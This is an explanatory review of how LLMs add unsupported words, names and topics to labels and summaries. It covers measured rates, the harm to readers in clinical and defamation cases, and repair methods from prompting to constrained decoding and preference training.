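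Belem and colleagues also gave the models 250 requests for a subtopic that fitted the theme but did not come up in the documents. In the prompt, they told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even for news it wrote a summary 29% of the time. Models gave the right answer less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations.

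GPT-3.5 had almost always answered correctly when Mu and colleagues asked it for COVID-19 topics in sports posts from the 1990s. Unlike COVID-19, the missing subtopics here were close to what the documents discussed, which probably made them harder to recognise as missing. A test with absurd requests may therefore make a model look more reliable than it is. For hotel reviews that mention only the rooms and the food, a better test would be to ask about the swimming pool.

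### Errors late in the summary, and four repairs

Points near the end of a summary were more likely to be wrong than earlier ones, for all five models and all set sizes. The first three positions were an exception, because models often opened with a general remark that matched no reference fact. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to finish with one or two "takeaways". A model that keeps writing after it runs out of relevant facts would produce much the same pattern, so the late errors are not necessarily inventions. A reader with little time can still check the last few points first.

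The researchers also tried to trace wrong points to a document by looking for shared strings of 50 characters. In three of the five models, wrong points came slightly more often from the last documents in the prompt.

They then tested four simple repairs on finished summaries of two documents. The table shows the change in F1, which combines the share of a summary's points that are correct with the share of reference facts it covers. Each range spans the results for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.

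| Repair | News | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first five points | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.5 to +2.3 |
| Delete points off the subtopic | −2.6 to −1.5 | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| Delete points that only reword the subtopic | −1.2 to −0.9 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Delete repeated points | −1.0 to −0.3 | −0.1 to +0.5 |

The crudest repair method worked best, but none of the methods helped much. They cut hallucinated content by at most seven percentage points and removed up to 6% of the relevant information. The team suspects that the language models often chose the wrong points to delete. Many points also mixed new and repeated information, so deleting a point removed both.

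### Length, language and field

Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with the length of the article and were consistently higher for complex texts. Part of the effect of length may come from the summaries, because a limit of 20% allows a much longer summary for a longer article. Suppose that every 100 words have a 1% chance of containing an error. A summary of 100 words then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but one of 1,000 words has a chance of

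1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The length of the summary also affects comparisons between models. On Vectara's old test, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had eleven times Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of unsupported content (7.7% against 0.7%), but its summaries were about twice as long, so its rate per 100 words was about five times as high. Rates on long articles may also be high because the checker raises more false alarms there, as some checkers did with long novels.

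*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measured a related problem in question answering. Models received a long set of documents and were asked about things that did not exist in it. Most models made up answers more often when the input was longer. Mistral Large 3 did so 28% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 40% at 128,000 and 36% at 200,000. GLM-4.5 made up no answers at 32,000 tokens. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, made up answers 96% of the time at 128,000.

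There is less evidence on how unsupported content varies by language, because Belem and colleagues tested only English. Ryu and colleagues collected summaries in 24 languages of English news, and their results suggest that the differences can be large. An LLM judge rated the small model Qwen3.5-2B's summaries far higher for agreement with the source in Korean than in Georgian, although the judge itself may have been less reliable in Georgian.

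Rates also differ between fields. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models search databases and write down what they found, then counted the findings that contained true information that the data did not support. Most of the models tested had a rate of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 5.0% for company filings, 6.2% for hospital records and 1.1% for GLOBEM, a set of data from phones and wearable devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 2.6% for company filings and 0% for the other two. These rates exclude false additions, so the total rate of unsupported findings could be higher.

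### How often the names are wrong

Some of the errors in the hospital records were names that were not in the source. A database query had returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models added other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. A reader could easily mistake the added drugs for part of the record.

None of the rates in this section for summaries by newer models are given separately for names. Li and colleagues measured how often newer models restore a name, but only in texts where the researchers had planted a false one. The most detailed count for ordinary summaries is still by Cao and colleagues, who found that 14.8% of the names, dates and numbers in BART's summaries were false or unconfirmed, or roughly one for every two summaries. A current model without BART's training on XSum probably has a much lower rate.

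Wrong names were already hard to spot at that time. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested changed the name of the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith to "Zac Goldwin" and described him as competing to become Labour's candidate. "Goldwin" looks like an ordinary English surname, so a reader without the article would have no reason to question it.

For newer models, the best count of invented names alone comes from programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented names for packages, which are bundles of code that programmers install by name. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they mentioned. The best model in a comparable test from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 3.59%, so newer models had not solved the problem. But unlike a model that summarises a document, these models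 had no source text to copy the names from.

In the same test, the ranking of models depends on whether the rate is calculated per name or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name but the lowest rate per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests. If refusals contain no invented names, its rate among the requests it answered was about 3.1%.

### Summary rates side by side

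As with topic words, only rows with the same unit and definition are comparable, and even then the documents may differ.

| Model | Source and year | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early summarisers | Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | One-sentence summary | Three annotators marked the same word as unfaithful | 73–79% |
| BART | Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Name, date or number | False or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
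| Models on the old leaderboard | Vectara, August 2025 | Summary of a short document | Flagged by HHEM | 0.6–29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Vectara, late 2025 | Summary, new test set | HHEM score below 0.5 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vectara, late 2025 | Summary, new test set | HHEM score below 0.5 | 13.6% |
| Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 | *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025 | Summary or other response | Flagged by FaithJudge | 6.3–20.7% |
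| GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and older models | Ding and colleagues, 2025 | Summary sentence | Plainly unfaithful | 15% |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and older models | Ding and colleagues, 2025 | Summary sentence | Unfaithful, or needs outside knowledge to confirm | 24% |
| Five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Belem and colleagues, 2024 | Bullet point, news | Matches no reference fact | 20–45% |
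| Five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Belem and colleagues, 2024 | Bullet point, conversations | Matches no reference fact | 52–75% |
| Five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Belem and colleagues, 2024 | Wrong bullet point, news | Fabricated, according to human readers | 0–9% |
| Five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Belem and colleagues, 2024 | Request for a missing subtopic | Model writes a summary anyway | 29–79% |
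| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Hunt Instead of Wait*, 2026 | Finding from a database | True but not supported by the data | 4.1% on average |
| Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026 | Package name, no source text | Invented | 3.6–5.0% |

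## What harm unsupported words do

Some errors matter far more than others, but an error rate measures only how often they occur. A label that uses three synonyms for the documents' own words does worse in a word search than a label with one wrong town, though only the wrong town is likely to mislead anyone. A checker therefore needs to record the severity of errors separately from their frequency.

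### A simple grading

The harm from an unsupported word depends on whether it changes what a reader believes the documents say, whether the reader would notice that it is unsupported, and what people do with the label or summary. The grades below are a rule of thumb based on these questions.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, harmless | The reader believes what the documents would have told them | "Doctor" for "physician" |
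| 1, nuisance | The reader sees that something is wrong and loses time | "Dorffiefskee" in a list of topic words |
| 2, misleading | The reader believes something false, but little depends on it or someone will check the documents first | "Leeds" in the label for the swimming pool, in a tool for browsing |
| 3, serious | The reader believes something false, and someone may act on it without checking | "Severe" for "moderate" in a patient's summary |

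The last example is a real one from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, in which ten physicians commented on summaries of patients' records. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate", an error that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Searching the record for the word "severe" would miss this error if the word appeared there in another context.

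Whether this kind of error is tolerable depends on how the model is used. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in several Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes added an average body temperature nobody had recorded. Nurses had to confirm every note, but a plausible temperature is easy to overlook. The team judged the remaining risk unacceptable and now shows the recorded vital signs directly. They still use the model to summarise findings from radiology and examination reports, where its output seemed more reliable.

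### Do absent names and non-words mislead readers?

Doi and colleagues argue that names and non-words missing from the documents are harmful because they "may induce misinterpretation of topics". They didn't test this by showing the topics to readers.

The argument that unsupported words mislead readers is convincing for names. "Watson" in a list of topic words could make a reader think that the news texts cover a person called Watson or IBM's computer system of that name, and nothing about the word looks wrong.

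The argument is weaker for non-words, because a reader who sees "dorffiefskee" is more likely to be puzzled than to form a false belief, and the other four words in the list usually still convey the theme. A non-word is more harmful when it looks like a technical term, as "basilar ganglia" does, or when the reader doesn't know the language well. Non-words can also make documents harder to find, because nobody will search for them.

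No published experiment seems to have changed a single word in a label or topic and measured what readers then believed. Such a test would be easy to run. Two groups would see the same labels, except that one group's label for the pool story would include "Leeds". Both groups would then say where the pool was and which documents they would open. For now, the evidence has to come from studies of larger suggestions and of other kinds of automatic advice.

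### How suggested topics steer analysts

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether topics suggested by a model influence people who analyse documents. Four policy experts worked on transcripts of eight hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. GPT-4 suggested the topics, using a slightly modified version of TopicGPT.

In the first stage, two experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's suggestions and two without. The pair with suggestions mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own, and ended up with 12 topics, while the other pair had 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. GPT-4's list did not cover five of these at all, including "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts defended firmly although it took up little of the interviews.

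In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one with GPT-4's assignments on screen and one without. The table shows each expert's agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance.

| Expert | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% |

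Average reading speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, excluding the fourth expert, who was interrupted. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, meaning that the experts stayed close to the first answer they saw.

The effect ranged from 3 percentage points for the third expert to 55 for the fourth. Each expert worked on different transcripts in the two conditions, so some of the variation could come from the documents. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats paragraphs as separate observations even though they came from only four people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample.

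Higher agreement can be good, because some suggestions may have reminded the experts of topics they would have overlooked. The study can't separate this effect from anchoring, because it had no independent correct answers to compare against and the researchers planted no errors. It shows that suggested topics can steer an analysis, but it doesn't measure how often analysts accept false ones.

The experts caught at least one misleading word. GPT-4 had proposed the label "Gender Studies" for material that they thought belonged under "Gender Issues". Gender studies is an academic field rather than a set of social problems, so a reader looking for research on gender could open the wrong interviews.

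### Do people notice when a suggestion is wrong?

The closest experiment with deliberately wrong labels comes from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

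| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, although they had the image in front of them. Someone who reads a topic label often has no document open. But a label can be easier to check than a mammogram, since a reader who opens the pool story can quickly see that it doesn't mention Leeds. Because of these differences, the percentages don't carry over to topic labels.

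Wrong labels can also lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of older software that reads electrocardiograms. In that study, clinicians accepted a false label of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners they did not need.

Text drafts have produced better results, though on very little evidence. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found only one invention, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error and six readers are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but experience seems to have helped, as it did in the mammogram study.

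In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students describing their own use of AI reported finding errors that are easy to check, such as references that don't exist. They had more trouble with subtle errors in unfamiliar subjects. Self-reports like these probably overstate how well people spot errors, because nobody can report an error they never noticed.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot than wrong content, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

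### Severity in clinical summaries

Medicine has the best data on severity, but even there few researchers measure it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which only one analysed the risks to patients. The checklist also cites hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The 1.47% comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write 450 notes in 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or workflow and the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

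| | Unsupported sentences in the notes | Relevant sentences left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an unsupported sentence was much more likely to be a major error than an omission was. But omissions were so common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major unsupported sentence, as the last row, calculated from their totals, shows. A checker who looks only for added words would miss most of the major errors.

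Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 got the context wrong and 20 gave a wrong cause. The negations mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. A negation may differ from the truth by only a "no" or "not", which almost certainly occurs somewhere in the transcript, so a word search would rarely find the error. Major errors were most common in the plan, the part of the note that often contains instructions for colleagues or patients.

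The number of unsupported sentences also varied widely between workflows. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences and 25 of the 84 major ones. The best experiments had one or two major unsupported sentences in 25 notes.

The team graded the consequences of major errors on a five-level scale, from "minor" to "catastrophic", based on certification rules for medical devices. The scale takes into account both the injury and the number of patients. An error that could kill one patient is "major" on this scale, and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". Considering the number of people affected is useful for labels too, because many people may rely on the same label.

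These grades are doctors' judgments of what could happen, and the study did not follow patients to see what happened. It tested a single model, and its 450 notes came from only 25 consultations, so they provide less evidence than notes from 450 separate consultations would. At least five authors worked at Tortus AI, according to the preprint by Asgari and colleagues (2024), and the first prompts came from the team's own product, so the team had an interest in good results.

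People also make mistakes in notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own totals come to 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note, although the two studies may have counted errors differently. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries and 12 in summaries by other clinicians.

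Only one of the 11 was a hallucination, according to the clinician who found it. The summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". In fact, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the next blood test had not yet been done. A reader who believed the summary would think the patient's diabetes was getting worse.

### False statements about people and companies

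Apple's incorrect summaries of news alerts, such as the one about Luigi Mangione, harmed the people they made false claims about. They also harmed the news organisations that had reported the stories correctly, because the summaries appeared to come from them. The BBC complained in December 2024. In January 2025 Apple promised to make the role of AI clearer, but after further criticism it suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It put summaries for other apps in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts.

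More recent cases involve Google's AI Overviews, which summarise web pages at the top of search results. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an overview had called him a convicted sex offender. According to the radio station CKOM, the Sipekne'katik First Nation had cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the overview, and later apologised publicly. MacIsaac said he feared for his safety on stage. He sued Google for $1.5 million, but Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he ended the case on 29 July 2026. No court therefore decided whether Google was liable.

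MacIsaac believes the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. If so, the name and the crimes may have appeared in the source pages, and a word search might have missed the error. The error is grade 3 because the concert's organisers had no obvious reason to doubt the overview and acted on it.

In Germany, two Munich publishers went to court after a Google AI overview linked them to scams and subscription traps. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google's system had confused them with other companies that were dubious. The overview appeared when people searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The query may have contributed to the error, much as a prompt that names a missing subject can lead a model to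 invent topics.

The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, partly because it contained assertions that were nowhere in the cited pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. These cases show how bad a single error can be, but people hear mainly about the worst errors, so we can't tell from such cases how often errors happen.

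### How a wrong label spreads

A wrong label can mislead its readers, as a false sentence in a summary does, and it can also affect people who never see it. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 complaints into 50 groups. A model labels one group "Refund fraud", but the 400 complaints in it are about late refunds. Another group contains 100 complaints that really are about fraud.

An employee who filters for fraud now gets 500 complaints, 400 of which are about late refunds. One who filters for late refunds misses all 400. A chart based on the labels will show five times as many fraud complaints as there are, and a manager who reads it may hire investigators when the company needs to pay refunds faster. Only one label in 50 (2%) is wrong, but it affects 4% of the complaints and most of those labeled as fraud.

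Later processing can make the error harder to find or correct. A system that merges groups by comparing only their labels and descriptions could put the late refunds in the same group as the real fraud. If another department copies the labels into its own database, the error will remain there even after someone corrects the original.

Model-written labels already reach many users. Murray and colleagues report that OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and CiteSpace, a tool for mapping research literature, both use language models to label topics. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025) argues that areas which appear often in policy documents can attract more funding because policymakers consider them urgent. An inflated count of an area's mentions could therefore influence a budget, though the paper presents this only as a possibility and documents no case.

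Non-words do a different kind of damage in a database, where they can keep records out of search results. If the 400 complaints had the label "Refund delagement", nobody would mistake them for fraud, but a filter for "delay" would miss them. An error that is grade 1 for someone who reads the label can be grade 2 or 3 for someone who relies on a search or a chart.

### The case for leaving most absent words alone

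Most absent words need no correction. Of the roughly 42 absent words in GPT-3.5's news topics, probably no more than eight were names or non-words. Deleting them all would probably also remove at least 34 others, many of them useful words such as "attorney". A strict check can also reject good labels that use broader terms, such as "Particle physics".

A strict word check also gives false reassurance, since it might have passed the claims about MacIsaac.

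The search is still worth doing, even though most absent words are harmless. Reading 42 words takes a few minutes, and one wrong name among them could send every user of a database to the wrong documents. It makes sense to use the search to decide what to read, and to delete a word only after comparing it with the documents. Stricter rules make sense where an error would be grade 3, for example in a treatment plan or an accusation against a named person. In those cases the output can keep the source's own words, because losing a good synonym does little harm.

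## Preventing and repairing unsupported words

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try that first. Restricting the words a model can write requires control over the software that runs it, and repairing finished text requires extra model calls or manual editing.

### What to put in the prompt

The labelling prompt in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) gave the model Llama a list of keywords and asked for a label of at most four words, without punctuation or explanation. The prompt included no documents and no option to answer that the keywords had no common theme. The software also stopped the model after 12 tokens, which is enough for four ordinary words but could cut off a long name and leave a fragment that looks like a non-word.

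Murray and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt most affect the labels. For each group of papers, they gave OpenAI's models twelve key terms, the titles of the three most cited papers, and the names of the three most common journals. They then left parts out and measured how far the meaning of the labels shifted. Leaving out the journals changed little. Using only the titles changed the labels most and made more of them too vague, usually because the highly cited papers were not typical of their group. Twelve key terms gave much the same labels as sixteen, but fewer than twelve made the labels less specific. A prompt should therefore include key terms and the titles of typical papers rather than highly cited ones.

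The prompt can also ask for words from the text. The instruction to use only the given text roughly halved name corrections in summaries and may also help keep imported names out of labels. The prompt should still allow broader terms, or the model may just string together jargon.

The prompt also needs to let the model answer "no related topics". In tests by Mu and colleagues, the open models rarely used this option, but example topics in the prompt helped. Across the four models tested, the average rate of invented topics was 8% with examples and 18% without. Pham and colleagues recommend two or three examples. When they used five instead of two, the topics matched human categories less well.

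A prompt that combines these measures might read:

> Here are 12 key terms and 10 short excerpts from one group of documents. Write a label of two to five words for the group. Use words from the material where they fit. You may use a broader term if it covers all the excerpts. Do not add names, places or dates that are not in the material. If there is no common theme, answer "no common theme". Otherwise, copy passages that support the label from three different excerpts.

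This wording is a suggestion, and the effect of the whole combination still needs testing on the user's own documents.

Asking for fewer new labels can also reduce inventions. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), the model first had to answer whether an existing label fitted a group, and the software allowed only "yes" or "no". The model wrote a new label only after a "no". A bad early label can spread to later groups, so a person should check the first few labels before the system continues.

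### Restricting the words a model can write

Constrained decoding is a way to control which tokens a model can choose. At each step, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

where Z is the total old probability of all allowed tokens. If the allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.5, each becomes twice as likely.

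To limit a label to the source's vocabulary, the software has to check whole words. Suppose "inspectors" is split into the tokens "inspect" and "ors", and "swimmers" into "swim" and "mers". If the software allowed these tokens in any combination, the model could write "swimors". The annotation system in *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) avoids this by copying all the tokens of a word together.

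Restricting labels to whole words from the source would have blocked "dorffiefskee" in the news topics and "Leeds" and "restoruction" in the pool label. It would also have blocked "shutdown", which was a good word for the pool's closure, and it would rule out the label "particle physics" for papers that use neither word. Errors made from the source's own words would still get through, including misplaced names and the label "Two million swimmers".

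Researchers disagree about whether restrictions also make a model's answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that restrictions can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if they allow that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same. The new chance is the old one divided by the Z value at each step, which is never greater than 1. In the paper's experiments with open models on mathematics and word puzzles, ruling out invalid answers produced gains of up to 17.4%. The paper attributes much of the harm reported in earlier studies to differences in prompts and output formats.

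*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that restrictions can distort the choice among the allowed answers. An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a model can label the pool story only with words from the text, and it starts with "Pool" 60% of the time and "Roof" 40%. The only allowed second word is "repairs". After "Pool", the model strongly prefers the forbidden word "restoration" and gives "repairs" a probability of only 10%. After "Roof", it gives "repairs" a probability of 80%.

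| Label | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pool repairs | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 0.6 × 1 = 60% |
| Roof repairs | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | 0.4 × 1 = 40% |

Both labels become more likely, as the proof requires. But "Roof repairs" was originally five times as likely as "Pool repairs", and the restriction makes "Pool repairs" the more likely label. The proof also assumes a single correct answer that the restriction allows. A group of documents can have several good labels, and the best one may contain a forbidden word.

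Readers may not lose much if labels use only the documents' own terms. Murray and colleagues tested this with a quiz in which annotators saw a group's prominent papers and journals and chose its label from four options. They chose correctly for 70–94% of groups with labels made of key terms from the documents, and for 78–90% with labels written by GPT-4. The key-term labels did better in three of the four fields, but each field had only 50 groups. The annotators, who were among the paper's authors, found the key-term labels slower to use and mostly matched their keywords instead of understanding the topic.

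A softer restriction could keep more of the good terms. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a penalty that makes forbidden tokens less likely without ruling them out, so a model can still write a broader term if its probability is high enough. A model could also be allowed to use any word in the source or an ordinary dictionary. This would permit "shutdown" and "restoration" but block "restoruction", and it would block "Leeds" if the dictionary had no place names. It would still allow a wrong ordinary word, such as "guilty" for someone who has only been charged.

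### Choosing from a fixed list

Libraries have long used fixed lists of subject terms, such as the Library of Congress Subject Headings. Without help, language models often invent headings that sound right. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which only 23.3% of the headings GPT-3.5 suggested for theses were valid. Their system replaces each invented heading with the real one closest in meaning. The system in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) also lets language models write keywords freely first, then uses a smaller model to match them to a fixed list. In *Better Recommendations* (2025), a program checks suggested headings against the Library of Congress's online service.

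These systems can ensure that a heading exists, but not that it describes the document. The closest heading may be a poor match. If the list lacks "thanksgivukkah", a system might replace it with "Hanukkah" and lose half the meaning. It is safer to keep the model's original term beside the replacement and have a person review the least similar pairs. The list also needs updating as new subjects appear. Enforcing a long list while the model writes can slow the model down, as *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

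### Training a model to say that a topic is missing

The open models often failed to use the "no related topics" option, so Mu and colleagues trained one of them, Mistral-7B, to use it. They built the training data from the model's mistakes.

1. They gave the model newsgroup posts and asked for topics on a subject that the posts did not cover, such as COVID-19.
2. They replaced the invented topics with "No relevant topics". This became the accepted answer, and the model's original output became the rejected one.
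3. To make topic names consistent, they built other pairs in which the accepted answer used a standard form, such as "Baseball" instead of "baseballs".
4. They discarded cases that needed no change. This left 900 pairs about missing topics and 2,500 about names, of which they used 2,800 for training and 600 for validation.
5. They trained the model to prefer the accepted answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

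For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here, a is the accepted answer and r is the rejected one. The model in training gives them the probabilities p(a) and p(r), and an unchanged copy of the original model gives them p₀(a) and p₀(r). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the accepted answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

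The training required no ranking of answers by hand and ran on a single graphics processor. The researchers then repeated their tests with missing subjects, using 100 new posts of each kind. The table shows how often the model invented a topic before and after training.

| Posts | Missing subject | With example topics | Without example topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | COVID-19 | 5% → 0% | 13% → 3% |
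| Sports | Vehicles | 9% → 0% | 2% → 8% |
| Computers | COVID-19 | 0% → 0% | 36% → 1% |
| Computers | Vehicles | 2% → 0% | 2% → 7% |
| Politics | COVID-19 | 14% → 3% | 46% → 15% |
| Politics | Vehicles | 10% → 3% | 5% → 26% |
| **Average** | | **7% → 1%** | **17% → 10%** |

With example topics in the prompt, training nearly eliminated invented topics. Without them, training made the model invent COVID-19 topics less often but vehicle topics more often. The training requests included COVID-19, so the model may partly have learned to reject that subject rather than missing subjects in general.

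The increase for vehicles came with an improvement in correct answers. Before training, the model never gave the right answer to these requests without examples, but after training, in 50–60% of cases, it correctly reported that the topic was missing.

A model that has learned to refuse may also miss topics that are present. When the posts covered the requested subject and the prompt included examples, training raised the share of posts given a suitable topic from 68% to 70% for sports and from 28% to 65% for politics, but lowered it from 100% to 93% for computers. Without examples, the trained model failed on 19% of sports posts and 30% of politics posts. That many misses would be unacceptable to someone who needs to find every complaint about refunds.

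Without special training, GPT-3.5 did as well as Mistral-7B on the sports posts. Mistral-7B also dates from 2023, so it is worth trying a newer model with example topics before training one.

### Asking for evidence and trying again

Supporting passages make errors in a label easier to find, but they don't prevent them. Users can prompt the model to quote passages from several documents, and a program can check that each passage appears word for word in its source document. A person or an LLM judge still has to decide whether the passages support the label.

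If a check fails, the system can ask the model again. Pham and colleagues used a program to detect invalid topic assignments, told the model what was wrong and allowed up to ten retries, which resolved every case. The whole process cost about $100 per collection in 2023. But the program treated "None" as an error, so a document that fitted no topic would still have been assigned one. A retry system should accept "no related topics" as a final answer.

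Murray and colleagues use a similar loop for labels. It rejects labels that are too long, duplicated or closer in meaning to another group than to their own, and lists them in the next prompt as labels to avoid. The loop doesn't check for unsupported words, but a search for names that don't appear in the source text could easily be added to it. Such a check is most useful early in the process. *Qualitative Insights Tool (QualIT)* (2024) checks key phrases after extracting them and before grouping the documents, which can stop an invented phrase from influencing the groups.

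### Repairing names

Early attempts to reduce wrong names focused on retraining the summariser. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) describes an article about a science competition to be streamed on YouTube, which BART summarised as a competition on "the internet education site Gumtree".

The researchers marked each training example as low, medium or high according to the share of names in its summary that also appeared in the article. They trained BART to follow these marks, then requested "high" for every new summary. They compared this method with an earlier one that edited finished summaries, replacing names absent from the source with names of the same type that appeared in it. Annotators rated 50 summaries from each system, and one summary could contain both kinds of error.

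| System | Names found in the source | Faithful summaries | Summaries that add material | Summaries that misrepresent the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 54.1% | 15% | 54% | 39% |
| BART with replaced names | 55.6% | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| BART trained with marks | 59.4% | 28% | 41% | 37% |

Replacing names made more summaries faithful, but it also raised the share that misrepresented the source from 39% to 57%. A name taken from the source can still be wrong for the sentence, and a search for names absent from the source will no longer find the error. Anyone who replaces a name should therefore check the whole statement again.

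In *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Berezin and Batura (2023) hid technical terms and other names in scientific papers and trained BART to restore them. The share of correct names in its summaries rose from 86% to 93%. This method requires retraining the model, so it is of little use to someone who relies on a commercial one.

### Newer repairs

More recent methods use a language model to edit the finished summary. In Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, the model scores a summary against its article, edits it if the score is less than perfect, and repeats this up to five times. With Llama 3.3 70B, a score based on questions and answers rose from 2.43 to 3.64. An older program that deletes wrong names reached 2.68. But two other automatic scores barely changed with the Llama edits.

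The paper also reports an "editing success rate" of 98.6%, but this counts every faulty summary that the model changed, correctly or not. The loop stops when the model accepts the summary, and its balanced accuracy as a judge was only about 75%. The summaries came from older systems, so the results may differ for the subtler errors of newer models. Asking the model to find the wrong words before editing gave better results than asking for an edit alone.

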